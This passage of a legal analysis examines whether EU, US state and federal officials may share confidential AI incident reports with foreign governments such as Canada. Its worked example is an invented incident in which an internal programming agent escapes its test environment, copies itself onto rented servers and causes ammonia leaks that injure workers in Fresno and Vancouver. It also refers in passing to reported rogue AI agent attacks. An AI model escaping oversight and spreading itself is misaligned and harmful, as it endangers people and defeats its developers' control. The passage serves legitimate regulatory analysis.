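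**Necessity.** The paragraph does not specify what the exchange must be necessary for. The safest answer is a purpose of the AI Act, such as protecting health and safety in the Union. If copies of the escaped model were still running in Vancouver and could reach European networks, the AI Office would need Canadian help and could easily justify sharing. If the danger had passed and Canada only wanted to learn from the accident, the case for sharing would be weaker, although a regulator could argue that both sides need to share lessons to prevent a repeat. Necessity also limits how much the AI Office may share. Canada might need the server addresses but not the full root cause analysis.

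**International and trade agreements.** This condition rarely decides a case by itself. An official has to check whether an existing agreement regulates the exchange, for example through a clause on how each side treats the other's confidential information. Separately, EU data protection law still applies to any personal data in the file. Reports under the code describe the victims or the affected group, so officials would have to remove victims' names or find a lawful basis for sending them.

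The AI Act's term "regulatory authority" excludes some of the bodies that would most naturally receive a warning. A foreign ministry conducts diplomacy and does not normally regulate companies. Most AI safety institutes test models and do research but cannot give orders to developers. The Cyber Resilience Act's provision on sharing information uses the broader phrase "relevant authorities", which suggests that EU legislators could have included ministries and institutes in the AI Act if they had wanted to.

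Canada, for example, has no obvious regulator of frontier models, and its proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025. British Columbia's workplace safety regulator would satisfy the wording and would have good reason to investigate injuries to seven workers, but it could do little with an analysis of how a model evaded its safeguards.

This condition would also make it hard for the EU to copy the US-China channel that Karson and Koh proposed, which foreign ministries might host. Under Article 78, the Cyberspace Administration of China could receive reports because it is a regulator, but the Chinese foreign ministry could not. Perhaps a ministry could carry a sealed message to a regulator under an agreed procedure, but it could not itself keep or use the information.

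The Act does not define "adequate" confidentiality or set up a procedure for deciding which countries qualify. The word "guaranteeing" suggests that an informal assurance would not be enough. An arrangement would presumably have to bind the receiving officials to secrecy, limit how they use the information, restrict onward sharing and protect the report from public-records requests.

The result differs among four kinds of recipient.

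| Possible recipient | Regulatory authority of a third country? | When sharing might be necessary | Main confidentiality problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Not in the ordinary sense | To reach the right agency quickly in a crisis | It may pass the information to other ministries or use it in negotiations |
| AI safety institute | Usually not, unless it also has regulatory powers | To diagnose a fault or look for it in other models | Outside researchers and industry partners may have access |
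| US state agency | Probably, if it supervises developers | When the developer or its servers are in that state | State records law may not protect a file received from Brussels |
| UN body | No | To warn many countries at once | Member governments may expect to see what the body receives |

The state agency is the most uncertain of these. The New York office that will receive incident reports belongs to a financial regulator and seems to fit the wording better than California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters. It is also unclear whether the arrangement must be with the agency or with the United States. Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries with which they have concluded" arrangements, and "which" could refer to the authorities or to the countries. The EU could sign an arrangement with the New York agency directly if it refers to the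 authorities, but the US federal government would have to take part if it refers to the countries.

New York would then have to guarantee secrecy. The state exempts developers' reports from its public-records law, but that exemption might not cover a file from the AI Office, even one about the same incident. The state might have to rely on another exemption or change its law.

A confidentiality promise from a UN body would not be enough, because the fifth paragraph does not mention international organizations. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, parts of which also apply to AI systems, allows the Commission to exchange market surveillance information with foreign regulators or international organizations under agreements that include reciprocal terms and equivalent confidentiality. This might eventually allow a UN body to receive reports about high-risk systems. The regulation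 fits reports on general-purpose models less well, and it also requires an agreement first.

### Has anyone signed an arrangement?

The Commission's arrangement with Singapore comes closest among the AI cooperation documents. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced it in *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024). It connects the AI Office with Singapore's AI safety institute, which is at a university, and with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media. Unlike most partners in AI safety cooperation, Singapore has put forward a body that could count as a regulatory authority.

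But the arrangement covers sharing expertise, testing models together, and developing benchmarks, standards and research. The announcement mentions neither incident reports nor confidentiality guarantees. In MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting*, the two sides reaffirmed that they wanted to implement the arrangement and planned to explore exchanges on evaluating language models. Under the wider partnership, set out in *EU SGP Digital Partnership*, published by Singapore's trade ministry (MTI), they "may consider negotiating legally binding agreements in the future". On the published terms, the AI Office could discuss testing methods with Singapore but could not rely on the arrangement to share a confidential incident report.

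Japan, South Korea and Canada have digital partnerships with the EU too. These are political frameworks for cooperation on subjects such as AI, chips and online platforms, and none seems to contain the guarantee that Article 78 requires. The United Kingdom has a trade agreement with the EU that provides for cooperation on unsafe products, but it doesn't give the UK a right to receive reports about frontier models. The Commission has also decided that Japan, South Korea and the UK protect personal data adequately, but those decisions don't guarantee the secrecy of a developer's technical information.

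In 2018 the Commission and Canada's health department signed an administrative arrangement for exchanging information on dangerous consumer products. It could be relevant to an AI toy that injured a child, but not to an escaped programming agent. Still, it shows that the Commission can negotiate such an exchange when both sides have a regulator and the subject is clearly defined.

Signing a new arrangement could also take time. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to conclude a competition agreement with the United States, because the Commission had bypassed the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The AI Act uses the word "arrangements", which leaves room for something less formal than a treaty. But if the foreign side wants binding promises in return, the Commission probably cannot make them alone. A member state could negotiate its own arrangement,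 since both the Commission and the member states have the power to share reports. It isn't clear whether Spain could use an arrangement that only the Commission had signed.

### Could the Commission warn a country without an arrangement?

Article 78(4) might allow authorities to share a report despite these restrictions. Under it, the preceding paragraphs do not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission and member states regarding the exchange of information and the "dissemination of warnings", including in "cross-border cooperation". It is unclear whether that covers a warning to a country outside the Union, such as Canada.

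The Commission can reasonably argue that this wording lets it send warnings to countries outside the Union. The paragraph does not limit warnings to the Union, and it sets aside the secrecy duty itself. If that duty does not apply to a warning, the Commission does not need the sharing power in the fifth paragraph.

The drafting history also partly supports this reading. The Commission's original 2021 proposal protected exchanges of information and warnings without mentioning cross-border cooperation. Algolia's *Article 70*, a copy of a later draft, does mention it. The older text already seemed wide enough to cover warnings among European authorities, so the added words may have been meant to reach further. The Cyber Resilience Act has an otherwise similar paragraph without them. It would also be strange if Europe's main AI regulator had to keep quiet about a dangerous model in Vancouver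 just because no confidentiality arrangement had been signed.

The opposing argument is that a clause leaving existing "rights" unaffected does not create new ones. The Commission has only the powers that the EU treaties and legislation give it, and the AI Act lets it send confidential information to third countries only under the fifth paragraph. If the fourth paragraph also allowed this, the Commission could avoid the four conditions by calling an exchange "cross-border cooperation". That would make the fifth paragraph pointless, and courts generally avoid such readings.

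EU legislation also often uses "cross-border" for borders between member states. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains Article 78, gives cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level" as the reason for confidentiality. The later draft that added cross-border cooperation also tightened the rules for sharing with third countries by requiring such sharing to follow international and trade agreements, so legislators probably did not mean the preceding paragraph to remove those rules.

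The case against sharing is much stronger for full reports and structured notices than for a bare alert. The fifth paragraph deals specifically with confidential information going to third countries, so its conditions should apply to those reports and notices. The fourth paragraph refers to warnings, and letting the Commission warn Canada without attaching the file would give effect to both paragraphs. The Commission could tell Canada that a model may be operating on servers in Vancouver and ask it to call the AI Office, as long as the message contained nothing confidential.

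An urgent alert might need to include one confidential fact, such as the model's name. The Commission could then argue that the reference to warnings is meant for protecting people from immediate danger. It might win, but it would be relying on an untested reading, and a developer that suffered losses could seek damages from the Union. Stanley Adams, who informed the Commission about illegal practices at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, won such a case in 1985 after the Commission failed to protect his identity.

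Member states may be better placed than the Commission to warn governments outside the Union. They conduct their own foreign policy and remain responsible for their national security, so they already have powers to give such warnings, and the fourth paragraph could preserve those powers. France might therefore be able to alert Canada when the AI Office could not. France would still have to respect its own secrecy laws, and it might not know about the incident, since reports on general-purpose models don't always reach national authorities.

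### Telling a government and telling the public

When authorities recall a dangerous product, European market surveillance law lets them warn the public about the risk, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office the same powers over the AI systems it supervises. In some cases, the AI Office could therefore inform Canada through a public warning, even without an arrangement for sharing information with Canada in confidence. This would be a poor solution if the warning helped others exploit the fault.

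This oddity lends some support to the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci's objection, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, that the AI Act does not distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to an authority. He is mainly concerned that companies will use trade secrecy to keep documents from European regulators. His account of Article 78 is not entirely reliable. He quotes it as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the enacted article does not contain those words. He also treats strict necessity as a threshold for disclosure, when it limits what authorities may request.

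Gauci's point is too broad as a criticism of foreign sharing, because the sharing power exists so that foreign regulators can receive information that newspapers cannot. But without an arrangement, a foreign regulator is hardly better placed than a newspaper to receive a report, even if it promises to keep the report secret.

The Act also lacks a quick way to resolve disputes over what is confidential. The closest thing to one is in the Commission's implementing regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force. It lets the Commission disclose information that a company considers confidential if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing.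 The procedure applies only in cases that may lead to a fine for a general-purpose AI provider, and it would be too slow for an alert about a model that was still spreading. Gauci's proposal to give companies 30 days to justify their secrecy claims would be even slower, though it might work for studying past incidents.

Even a confidential disclosure to a government may not be safe. In a case the Court of Justice decided in 1994, the Dutch electricity group SEP did not want the Commission to have a gas supply contract, because the Commission would normally pass it to the Dutch authorities and the Dutch state had a stake in a competing gas supplier. The Court held that the officials' duty of secrecy was not enough by itself to protect SEP. If a company objects on such grounds, the Commission must decide whether the document contains business secrets that it should withhold from the national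 authority, and must give the company a chance to go to court before passing the document on.

An AI developer could make the same argument about a foreign government that owns, funds or favors one of its competitors. A promise not to publish the report would not stop officials from using what they learned. A useful arrangement would have to restrict use as well as publication. Even then, the Commission might still need to hear from the developer before sending the most sensitive material.

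The EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents addresses a separate risk, that a journalist or competitor will request the correspondence. EU institutions must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine the public interest in international relations. Unlike the exception for commercial interests, this exception applies even if there is a stronger public interest in disclosure. The courts give the institutions considerable discretion in applying it, but the institutions must still explain the harm they expect.

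This exception can keep warnings exchanged between the Commission and Canada out of the press. It doesn't prevent the Commission from writing to a foreign government or authorise it to send confidential files. The exception covers documents held by the EU institutions, while requests to a national authority generally fall under that country's own freedom-of-information law. Canada would therefore want to know which national authorities would get a copy before it sent the Commission a sensitive warning.

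## May California, New York or Illinois send a report abroad?

European officials have an express power to share incident reports with foreign regulators, although they seem to lack the arrangements they need to use it. The California, New York and Illinois laws each have a clause on where officials may send a report, but none of these clauses mentions a foreign government. New York's wording might be broad enough to include one. Officials in California and Illinois probably cannot send Canada a copy of a report, but they are freer to give it a short warning.

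Foreign governments are likely to ask for incident reports. Ziosi (2026) expects many to want them when models cause serious harm within their borders, writing in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 whose lead writer is Scott Singer.

### Who may receive a report

California's clause, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to a short list of state and federal bodies. The Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same list. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) lets the state office send reports "to other governmental entities at their discretion".

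New York's clause is ambiguous, because "their" could refer to the entities that receive the reports. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the discretion as the office's. That must be right, since otherwise any government body could demand a report whenever it wanted one.

| | California | Illinois | New York |
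|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General or state emergency management agency | The office in the Department of Financial Services |
| To whom | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
| What | Incident reports; certain whistleblower reports | Incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments |
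| Trade secrets and security | Officials "shall strongly consider" the risks | Officials "shall strongly consider" the risks | The office "may consider" the risks |

The Illinois list capitalizes "State" in "State agencies", which normally means agencies of Illinois. California's list most likely refers to that state's own agencies too. Neither list clearly includes New York's office, and a foreign ministry, such as one in Ottawa, is even less likely to be covered.

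### Do the lists in California and Illinois shut out everyone else?

When a legislature names some things, courts often infer that it meant to exclude others. In a 2003 case on retirement benefits for coal miners, the US Supreme Court said this inference holds only when the named items form a group, so that leaving something out looks deliberate. The California and Illinois lists name only American public bodies. A legislator considering which governments might need a report would probably have thought of foreign ones, which suggests that their omission was deliberate.

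The mention of the Governor also suggests that the list of permitted recipients is closed. California's Office of Emergency Services is part of the Governor's office. If legislators thought it needed permission to show the Governor a report, they presumably did not think it was already free to show one to Canada. Legislators in California and Illinois also know how to include foreign authorities when they want to. Insurance laws in both states let regulators share certain confidential filings with "international" regulators that agree to keep them secret. Illinois's SB 315 uses the phrase "other governmental entities" in a rule about whose questions a developer's contact person must answer, but not in its sharing clause.

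The best reply is that the clause allows officials to send reports to the named bodies but doesn't forbid sending them to others. It lacks the word "only", which California's legislators used a few lines earlier in the need-to-know rule for reports on internal use.

A closed list would also restrict sharing within California. Cities and counties are not on it, so the Office of Emergency Services could not send a report about the invented ammonia leaks to the Fresno fire department or show it to an outside engineer. The Legislature is unlikely to have intended to keep such a report from firefighters.

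The legislative record does not settle whether California may send reports abroad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis available to legislators before the final votes, mentions the power to transmit reports but names no recipients. Committee staff may not have considered the list of recipients an important limit, or they may just have been summarizing. The bill followed recommendations from a working group convened by the Governor. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the group wanted a mandatory reporting system that shares reports. Sharing was therefore part of the plan from the start, but this is little evidence about sharing across borders.

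Even if the list is not exhaustive, the office still needs legal authority to send the report abroad. A state agency has only the powers that the legislature gives it and any that those powers reasonably imply. The office's main job is to coordinate emergency response within California, which easily implies a power to share the report with firefighters in Fresno. It does not easily imply a power to share the report with Canada to protect people in Vancouver, unless Canadian help would also protect Californians. A court would therefore probably rule against sending Canada the full report, whether or not it considered the list exhaustive.

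A regulation probably could not fix this. SB 53's reporting section lets the office make rules about which federal reporting requirements count as equivalent, but gives it no general power to make rules about sharing. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the Governor ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. Those regulations could require more of developers, but an agency cannot use a regulation to add a recipient to a closed list in a statute.

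### A warning without the report

The sharing clauses in all three states govern the transmission of reports but do not mention facts that an official learns from a report and passes on by telephone. A developer could argue that reading a report aloud also transmits it. That argument would probably succeed if the official gave a detailed account, but it is much weaker if the official gave only a two-sentence alert.

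California may also have a separate power to give such an alert. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's reporting portal belongs to its cybersecurity center, which the Office of Emergency Services runs. The page invites developers and the public to submit reports "confidentially" but gives no policy on who else may see them. Another California statute directs the center to warn government agencies and private partners about cyberattacks and to coordinate information sharing among them, while preserving business confidentiality. That duty doesn't seem to be limited to American agencies. A model that is taking over other people's machines is carrying out a cyberattack in any ordinary sense, so the center could reasonably warn Vancouver.

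Giving a foreign government the document itself could also weaken the document's protection in California. Under the state's public-records law, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a "member of the public" generally gives up the exemption. The law's definition of that term excludes federal, state and local officials acting in their official roles, but not foreign officials. A Canadian official might therefore count as a member of the public, and the agency might then be unable to use the exemption to refuse a newspaper's request for the same document.

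An exception covers disclosures to a governmental agency that agrees to keep the material confidential and gives access only to people its head has authorized in writing. If that exception includes foreign agencies, a signed promise from Canada would preserve the exemption. It would be sensible to get one before sending anything.

### Is Canada a "governmental entity" in New York?

In ordinary English, "governmental entity" includes the government of Canada. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines sixteen terms but not this one, so the statute does not specify whether the phrase has a narrower meaning.

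The strongest evidence that "governmental entity" in the RAISE Act covers only domestic bodies is that reports stay exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law after the office shares them. That law binds only state and local bodies in New York. It also uses "governmental entity" in its definition of an agency, where it means a body that works for the state or its municipalities. If the RAISE Act uses the phrase in the same way, the office may share reports only within New York.

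But that reading is too narrow, because it would also rule out sharing reports with the federal government. New York modeled its law on California's, which expressly allows such sharing, and the amended New York clause seems meant to give officials more freedom. The exemption makes sense without the narrow reading, because it still protects a report wherever New York's records law applies, though it has no effect elsewhere.

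Narayan (2026) takes a broader view in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, arguing that the office could already share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators have. If "governmental entities" includes California officials, it is harder to explain why it should exclude Canadian ones. The factors that the clause lists for the office to consider also support sharing with Canada. They include ongoing risks, legal obligations and the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities", all of which could apply to a foreign government.

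On the other hand, New York's commercial code explicitly defines "governmental unit" to include units of a foreign country's government. A judge could take the lack of similar wording in the RAISE Act as a sign that its drafters were not thinking about foreign governments, which is probably true. Courts often say that a broad phrase covers cases its drafters did not consider, but they may hesitate when the case involves foreign relations.

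The history of the law offers little help in choosing between the two readings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the bill, which describes the new office as a place to receive reports and help with transparency and safety, a purpose consistent with either reading.

The office could try to answer the question itself by rule. It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, and has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It does not appear to have issued a rule on sharing reports with foreign governments. Its rulemaking power is much wider than California's. The provision granting that power mentions "sharing plans and protocols",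 but in a sentence about reporting and publication requirements, so the phrase may refer to plans that developers must submit. Courts would give some weight to a rule that defined "governmental entities" to include foreign regulators, but they could still decide that the office had misread the statute.

New York therefore has the strongest legal case of the three for sharing a report with Canada, though that case is far from certain. The office also has a practical advantage because its parent department supervises New York branches of foreign banks and is used to dealing with regulators in other countries.

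### How much trade secrets and security count

If the law allows a state to share a report abroad, officials in California and Illinois must still "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This duty does not let the developer veto sharing, but the developer could cite it in court. For example, if California officials sent a report within an hour and kept no record of having weighed these risks, the developer could argue that they had skipped a mandatory step.

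In New York, the office "may consider, at its discretion" the same risks. It could decide that a spreading danger left no time to assess trade secrets. A court could still overturn a plainly unreasonable decision, such as sending a description of an unpatched security flaw to a government that had no need for it.

Public safety is on both versions of the list, and it can be a reason to share a report or to withhold it. A report that explains how a model got around its safeguards might help someone repeat the attack, but withholding it from Vancouver might leave people there in danger. The statutes refer to risks "when transmitting reports", so they seem to be mainly about the harm that sharing could do. An official may reasonably also consider the harm of withholding a report, since preventing that harm is usually the reason for sharing.

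New York's clause also lets the office pass on the risk summaries that large developers submit about their internal models, normally every three months. The clauses in California and Illinois do not mention these summaries, so if those lists are exhaustive, officials there may not be able to send them even to the federal government.

In the invented incident, the summaries could be more useful to Canadian investigators than the report. The escaped model was an internal programming agent, and an earlier summary might show whether the developer had seen signs that the model could leave its test environment. A rival laboratory would want the same information, so New York has good reason to use its discretion carefully. The state must take "reasonable" precautions to restrict the summaries to staff "authorized to know" their contents, a looser standard than California's.

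### Could a developer meet the 24-hour duty by calling Vancouver?

The 24-hour duty is to tell "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident. The three laws list law enforcement and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction" as examples, but do not explicitly require the authority to be American.

If the only people in danger were in Vancouver, the police there would have jurisdiction and could evacuate the warehouse. Police in San Francisco could do little except call Vancouver. A developer that called the Vancouver police itself would have a good argument that it had complied with the statute, and it would have served the statute's purpose of preventing deaths.

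The argument against letting a report to a foreign police force satisfy the duty is that state legislatures normally mean their own country's authorities unless they say otherwise. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the duty as reporting "to law enforcement" and doesn't suggest that a foreign force would qualify. SB 53 is also meant to keep California's own public authorities informed, though the separate report to the Office of Emergency Services would eventually do so.

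In the hypothetical incident, the danger is on both sides of the border. Because there is a leak in Fresno, the developer should call the authorities there as well as those in Vancouver. None of the three laws prevents this, because their sharing clauses apply only to officials.

This duty may also allow information to reach foreign governments despite the recipient lists. The lists in California and Illinois bind the Attorneys General and the offices that collect incident reports, but not a local police department that receives an urgent warning. Police in Fresno could contact police in Vancouver as they would about a fugitive or a bomb threat, subject to their own rules on investigations. Canadian authorities might therefore learn of an incident sooner from local police than from the California office that collects incident reports.

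An employee who wants to warn Canada is in a weaker position. California's sharing clause covers certain whistleblower reports, but it lets the state send them only to the same listed recipients. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the law's special protection for staff who report catastrophic risks covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee who wrote directly to a Canadian regulator could not safely rely on that protection.

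### What the Constitution allows a state to do

Even a state law that clearly allowed reports to be sent abroad would have to comply with the US Constitution, which gives the federal government most responsibility for foreign relations. States may not make treaties, and under the Compact Clause they need the consent of Congress to enter into any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power.

One of the first Supreme Court cases about this clause also involved Canada. In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), the Governor of Vermont wanted to hand George Holmes over to Lower Canada, where he was accused of murder. The Court split evenly and did not decide the case. But Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote for four justices that even an informal, unwritten understanding to surrender one man would be an agreement that Vermont could not make. On that view, a telephone call in which California shares a report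 and Canada promises to keep it secret might also be a forbidden agreement.

The Court later relaxed its approach in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), saying that states need consent only for agreements that could increase their power at the expense of the federal government. It has applied that test to agreements between states but has not squarely decided whether the test also applies to agreements with foreign governments. A district court in California applied similar reasoning in 2020, after the Trump administration challenged the state's agreement to link its carbon market with Quebec's. The judge upheld the agreement, partly because each side remained free to change its own rules, and the federal government later dropped its appeal. That agreement is far more ambitious than an incident hotline, since the two governments hold joint auctions.

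A single warning is probably not an agreement, but a standing arrangement is more likely to count as one. States usually avoid the issue by signing memoranda that create no legal obligations, as California has done on climate with Chinese government bodies. Some states have asked Congress to consent to emergency arrangements. In 1998, it approved one under which Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington can exchange help with British Columbia and Yukon. California is not a party to it. Congress later approved a similar agreement between ten northern states, including New York and Illinois, and four other Canadian provinces.

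The usual solution, a non-binding memorandum, is safest under the Compact Clause, but it also makes Canada's promise to keep a report secret non-binding. An arrangement between New York and the European Union would have the same problem, because the firmer New York's guarantee of confidentiality, the more the arrangement looks like an agreement that needs the consent of Congress. New York might avoid this by putting the guarantee in its own statute, which it could repeal at any time, and referring to that statute in the memorandum.

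The other constitutional risk comes from *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). Oregon allowed people in foreign countries to inherit from Oregonians only if their governments met certain conditions, including that heirs could keep the money. In applying this rule, state judges criticized communist governments. The Supreme Court struck down the rule as applied because Oregon was intruding into foreign affairs, even though no federal law or treaty forbade the rule. The Court has rarely relied on the case since, but the federal appeals court that covers California used it in 2012 to strike down a state law about insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide.

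The danger for a state office is having to choose among foreign governments. Suppose California sent reports to Canada but refused to send them to China because officials considered the Chinese government untrustworthy. That would be close to what the Oregon judges were doing, even though the caution is sensible and SB 53's instruction to consider national security comes close to encouraging it. An office would be safer with criteria that apply to any country, such as whether people there are in danger and whether local law would keep the report secret. China might fail the secrecy test, but the decision would rest on something state officials can properly assess.

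Sharing with China would carry the greatest legal risk. The federal government now has its own incident channel with Beijing and could object that California was interfering with it. It is unlikely to raise a similar objection to a call to Vancouver about a gas leak. Federal agreements can also displace state law, even without a vote in Congress.

### What becomes public anyway

A foreign government can read whatever a state publishes. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Both states must also include recommended changes to the law and any other information that their offices consider relevant to the safety of frontier models.

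These reports formally go to the governor and legislators. They only cover incidents in anonymized form, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as CalMatters (2026) pointed out about California's report. They may also leave out much more to avoid identifying the company. LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, though there are probably more by now. If only one incident happens in a year, it also can't be aggregated with others.

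California's first report may omit some of the most important events of 2026, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which SB 53 did not cover, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A foreign official who relied on the report could get a less complete picture of the year than from the newspapers.

The annual reports could still help governments compare trends, especially if New York uses its power to add safety information, but they come too late to serve as warnings.

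### Sacramento has to decide

Nine days after the ammonia leaks, the developer's report reaches the Office of Emergency Services. It describes an escaped programming agent and four injured workers in Fresno but does not mention Vancouver. An analyst in Sacramento has seen a news story about a similar leak in Vancouver and calls the developer, which confirms that the same model caused both leaks and that some copies may still be running. The developer does not have to answer. LawAI notes that the office lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior.

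The office can send the full report to the federal government, as long as it first considers the risks to trade secrets and security, which should take minutes for a report this short. The office can also tell Fresno's firefighters what they need to know, unless a court adopts the strictest reading of the recipient list.

Sending the report itself to Canada would be much riskier. The office has no clear power to do it, the document might lose its exemption in California, and the developer could ask a judge to intervene. If the developer gave permission, nobody would have much reason to sue, but that permission would not give the office the power to send the report.

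A careful lawyer would probably suggest phoning the Vancouver police instead. The caller could say that malicious software may have caused the leak, that it may still be active, and that warehouses should disconnect their refrigeration controls from the internet. The caller would not name the developer or send any documents. The call would rely on the cybersecurity center's duty to warn, contain nothing a competitor could use, and commit neither side to anything.

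Canadian engineers would soon want more details, such as the addresses of the rented servers and an explanation of how the model spread. The California office could ask the developer to give them these details directly. If the developer refused, the office's safest option would be to send everything it had to the federal government and tell the Canadians to ask there.

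## Once a report reaches Washington, may the federal government pass it on?

All three state laws let officials send incident reports to the federal government, so a foreign government that cannot get a report from a state will probably ask Washington next. The constitutional limits on state diplomacy do not apply to federal officials. But no federal law deals specifically with AI incident reports, and a criminal statute forbids federal officials from disclosing confidential business information without legal authority. In the invented incident, federal officials could probably warn Canada about the escaped programming agent within hours, but sending the developer's account of how the agent escaped would be legally riskier.

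### Do state secrecy rules follow the report?

On this route, a state office sends the report to a federal body, which then decides whether to tell a foreign government. The California and Illinois lists refer only to "the federal government", so a state office can choose the agency. The choice matters because some agencies have much clearer powers than others to work with foreign governments.

The state's confidentiality terms mostly do not bind federal agencies that receive a report. California's public-records exemption binds California agencies, and the state's instruction to consider trade secrets and security applies when the state transmits a report, not when a federal agency passes it on. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts records that another statute makes secret, but only if that statute is federal. A newspaper that failed to get the report from California could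 therefore request it from the federal agency, which would need grounds in federal law to refuse.

The most likely ground for withholding the report is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. California gave the developer such an assurance, but the federal agency may not have. A careful state office would get a written promise of confidentiality before sending the report, and could ask the agency to consult it before sharing the report further. The state laws do not require either step.

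Like the state exemptions, Exemption 4 applies only to requests from the public. Canadian officials could also make such a request, but US intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments this way. A different law is the main obstacle to a voluntary transfer.

### What the Trade Secrets Act punishes

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". This information includes a company's identity, processes, operations, style of work, confidential statistics and income, as well as its trade secrets. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job.

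The Act applies to anything a federal official learns at work, so it covers reports that California forwards as well as those that developers file directly with the federal government. It has no exception for friendly governments. It does not bind state officials, so California's office could not violate it by sharing a report with officials in Vancouver.

In the invented incident, the Act would probably protect much the same facts as EU professional secrecy. The description of how the agent escaped concerns the company's processes or operations, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret. The developer's name is sensitive if nobody has yet connected the developer to the leaks.

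Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's database of federal enforcement records lists two in fiscal year 2026 on its page *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, although that count may not cover the whole year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guide *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove that the official disclosed confidential information. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the official must also have known it was confidential. An official who warned Vancouver in an emergency, on a lawyer's advice, would be very unlikely to go to prison. The greater practical risk is that a developer asks a court to block a transfer the agency has approved.

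### What counts as "authorized by law"?

The leading case on this phrase is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), which FindLaw reproduces. As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to give the government information about its workforce and affirmative-action programs. When outsiders requested documents about its plants in Delaware and Michigan, the Defense Logistics Agency decided to release them, and Chrysler sued to stop the release.

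The Supreme Court rejected Chrysler's argument that FOIA's exemptions required the agency to keep the documents secret. An exemption allows an agency to withhold a document but doesn't forbid it to disclose one. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the Trade Secrets Act was aimed at leaks by individual employees and did not restrict decisions by the head of an agency, because under that reading any disclosure an agency head approved would be lawful, even if Congress had not authorized it.

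The remaining question was whether a Labor Department regulation on public disclosure made the release "authorized by law". The Court said that a regulation can do this if it affects people's rights and obligations, rests on power that Congress granted, and goes through the required procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. Congress need not have mentioned the exact disclosure, but a court must reasonably be able to conclude that the grant "contemplates the regulations issued". The Labor Department's regulation failed this test because the statutes behind it dealt with matters such as discrimination and government purchasing, and because the department had not sought comments. The Court also held that a general law letting departments manage their own records did not provide the necessary authority.

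*Chrysler* was about releasing documents to the public, and a court might be more lenient about a confidential transfer to a foreign regulator. But the Act prohibits making information known "in any manner", so an agency would be unwise to assume that keeping the transfer confidential makes it lawful. The agency needs a statute, or a regulation based on one, that covers sharing with foreign governments. Congress has passed such statutes for some fields, including antitrust enforcement, but not for AI incidents.

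The President could instead claim authority under the Constitution, which is also law and gives the President wide powers over foreign relations. Those powers might include warning another country of a danger. But the Court in *Chrysler* looked for a grant of authority from Congress and did not accept an executive order as a substitute. The government could answer that *Chrysler* had nothing to do with diplomacy. That answer seems fairly strong for a short warning about an immediate danger, but weaker for routinely sending companies' technical reports abroad.

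A developer cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act. It can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, and argue that the transfer would violate the Trade Secrets Act. To do that in time, it has to know about the transfer. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally notify a company before releasing its confidential information in response to a FOIA request, but the order doesn't cover a transfer an agency makes on its own initiative, so the developer might find out only after Canada had the report.

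The simplest way for the agency to avoid these restrictions is to get the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, the agency needs the legal authority that *Chrysler* requires, and federal cybersecurity law comes closest to providing it.

### Why it helps if the incident is also a cyberattack

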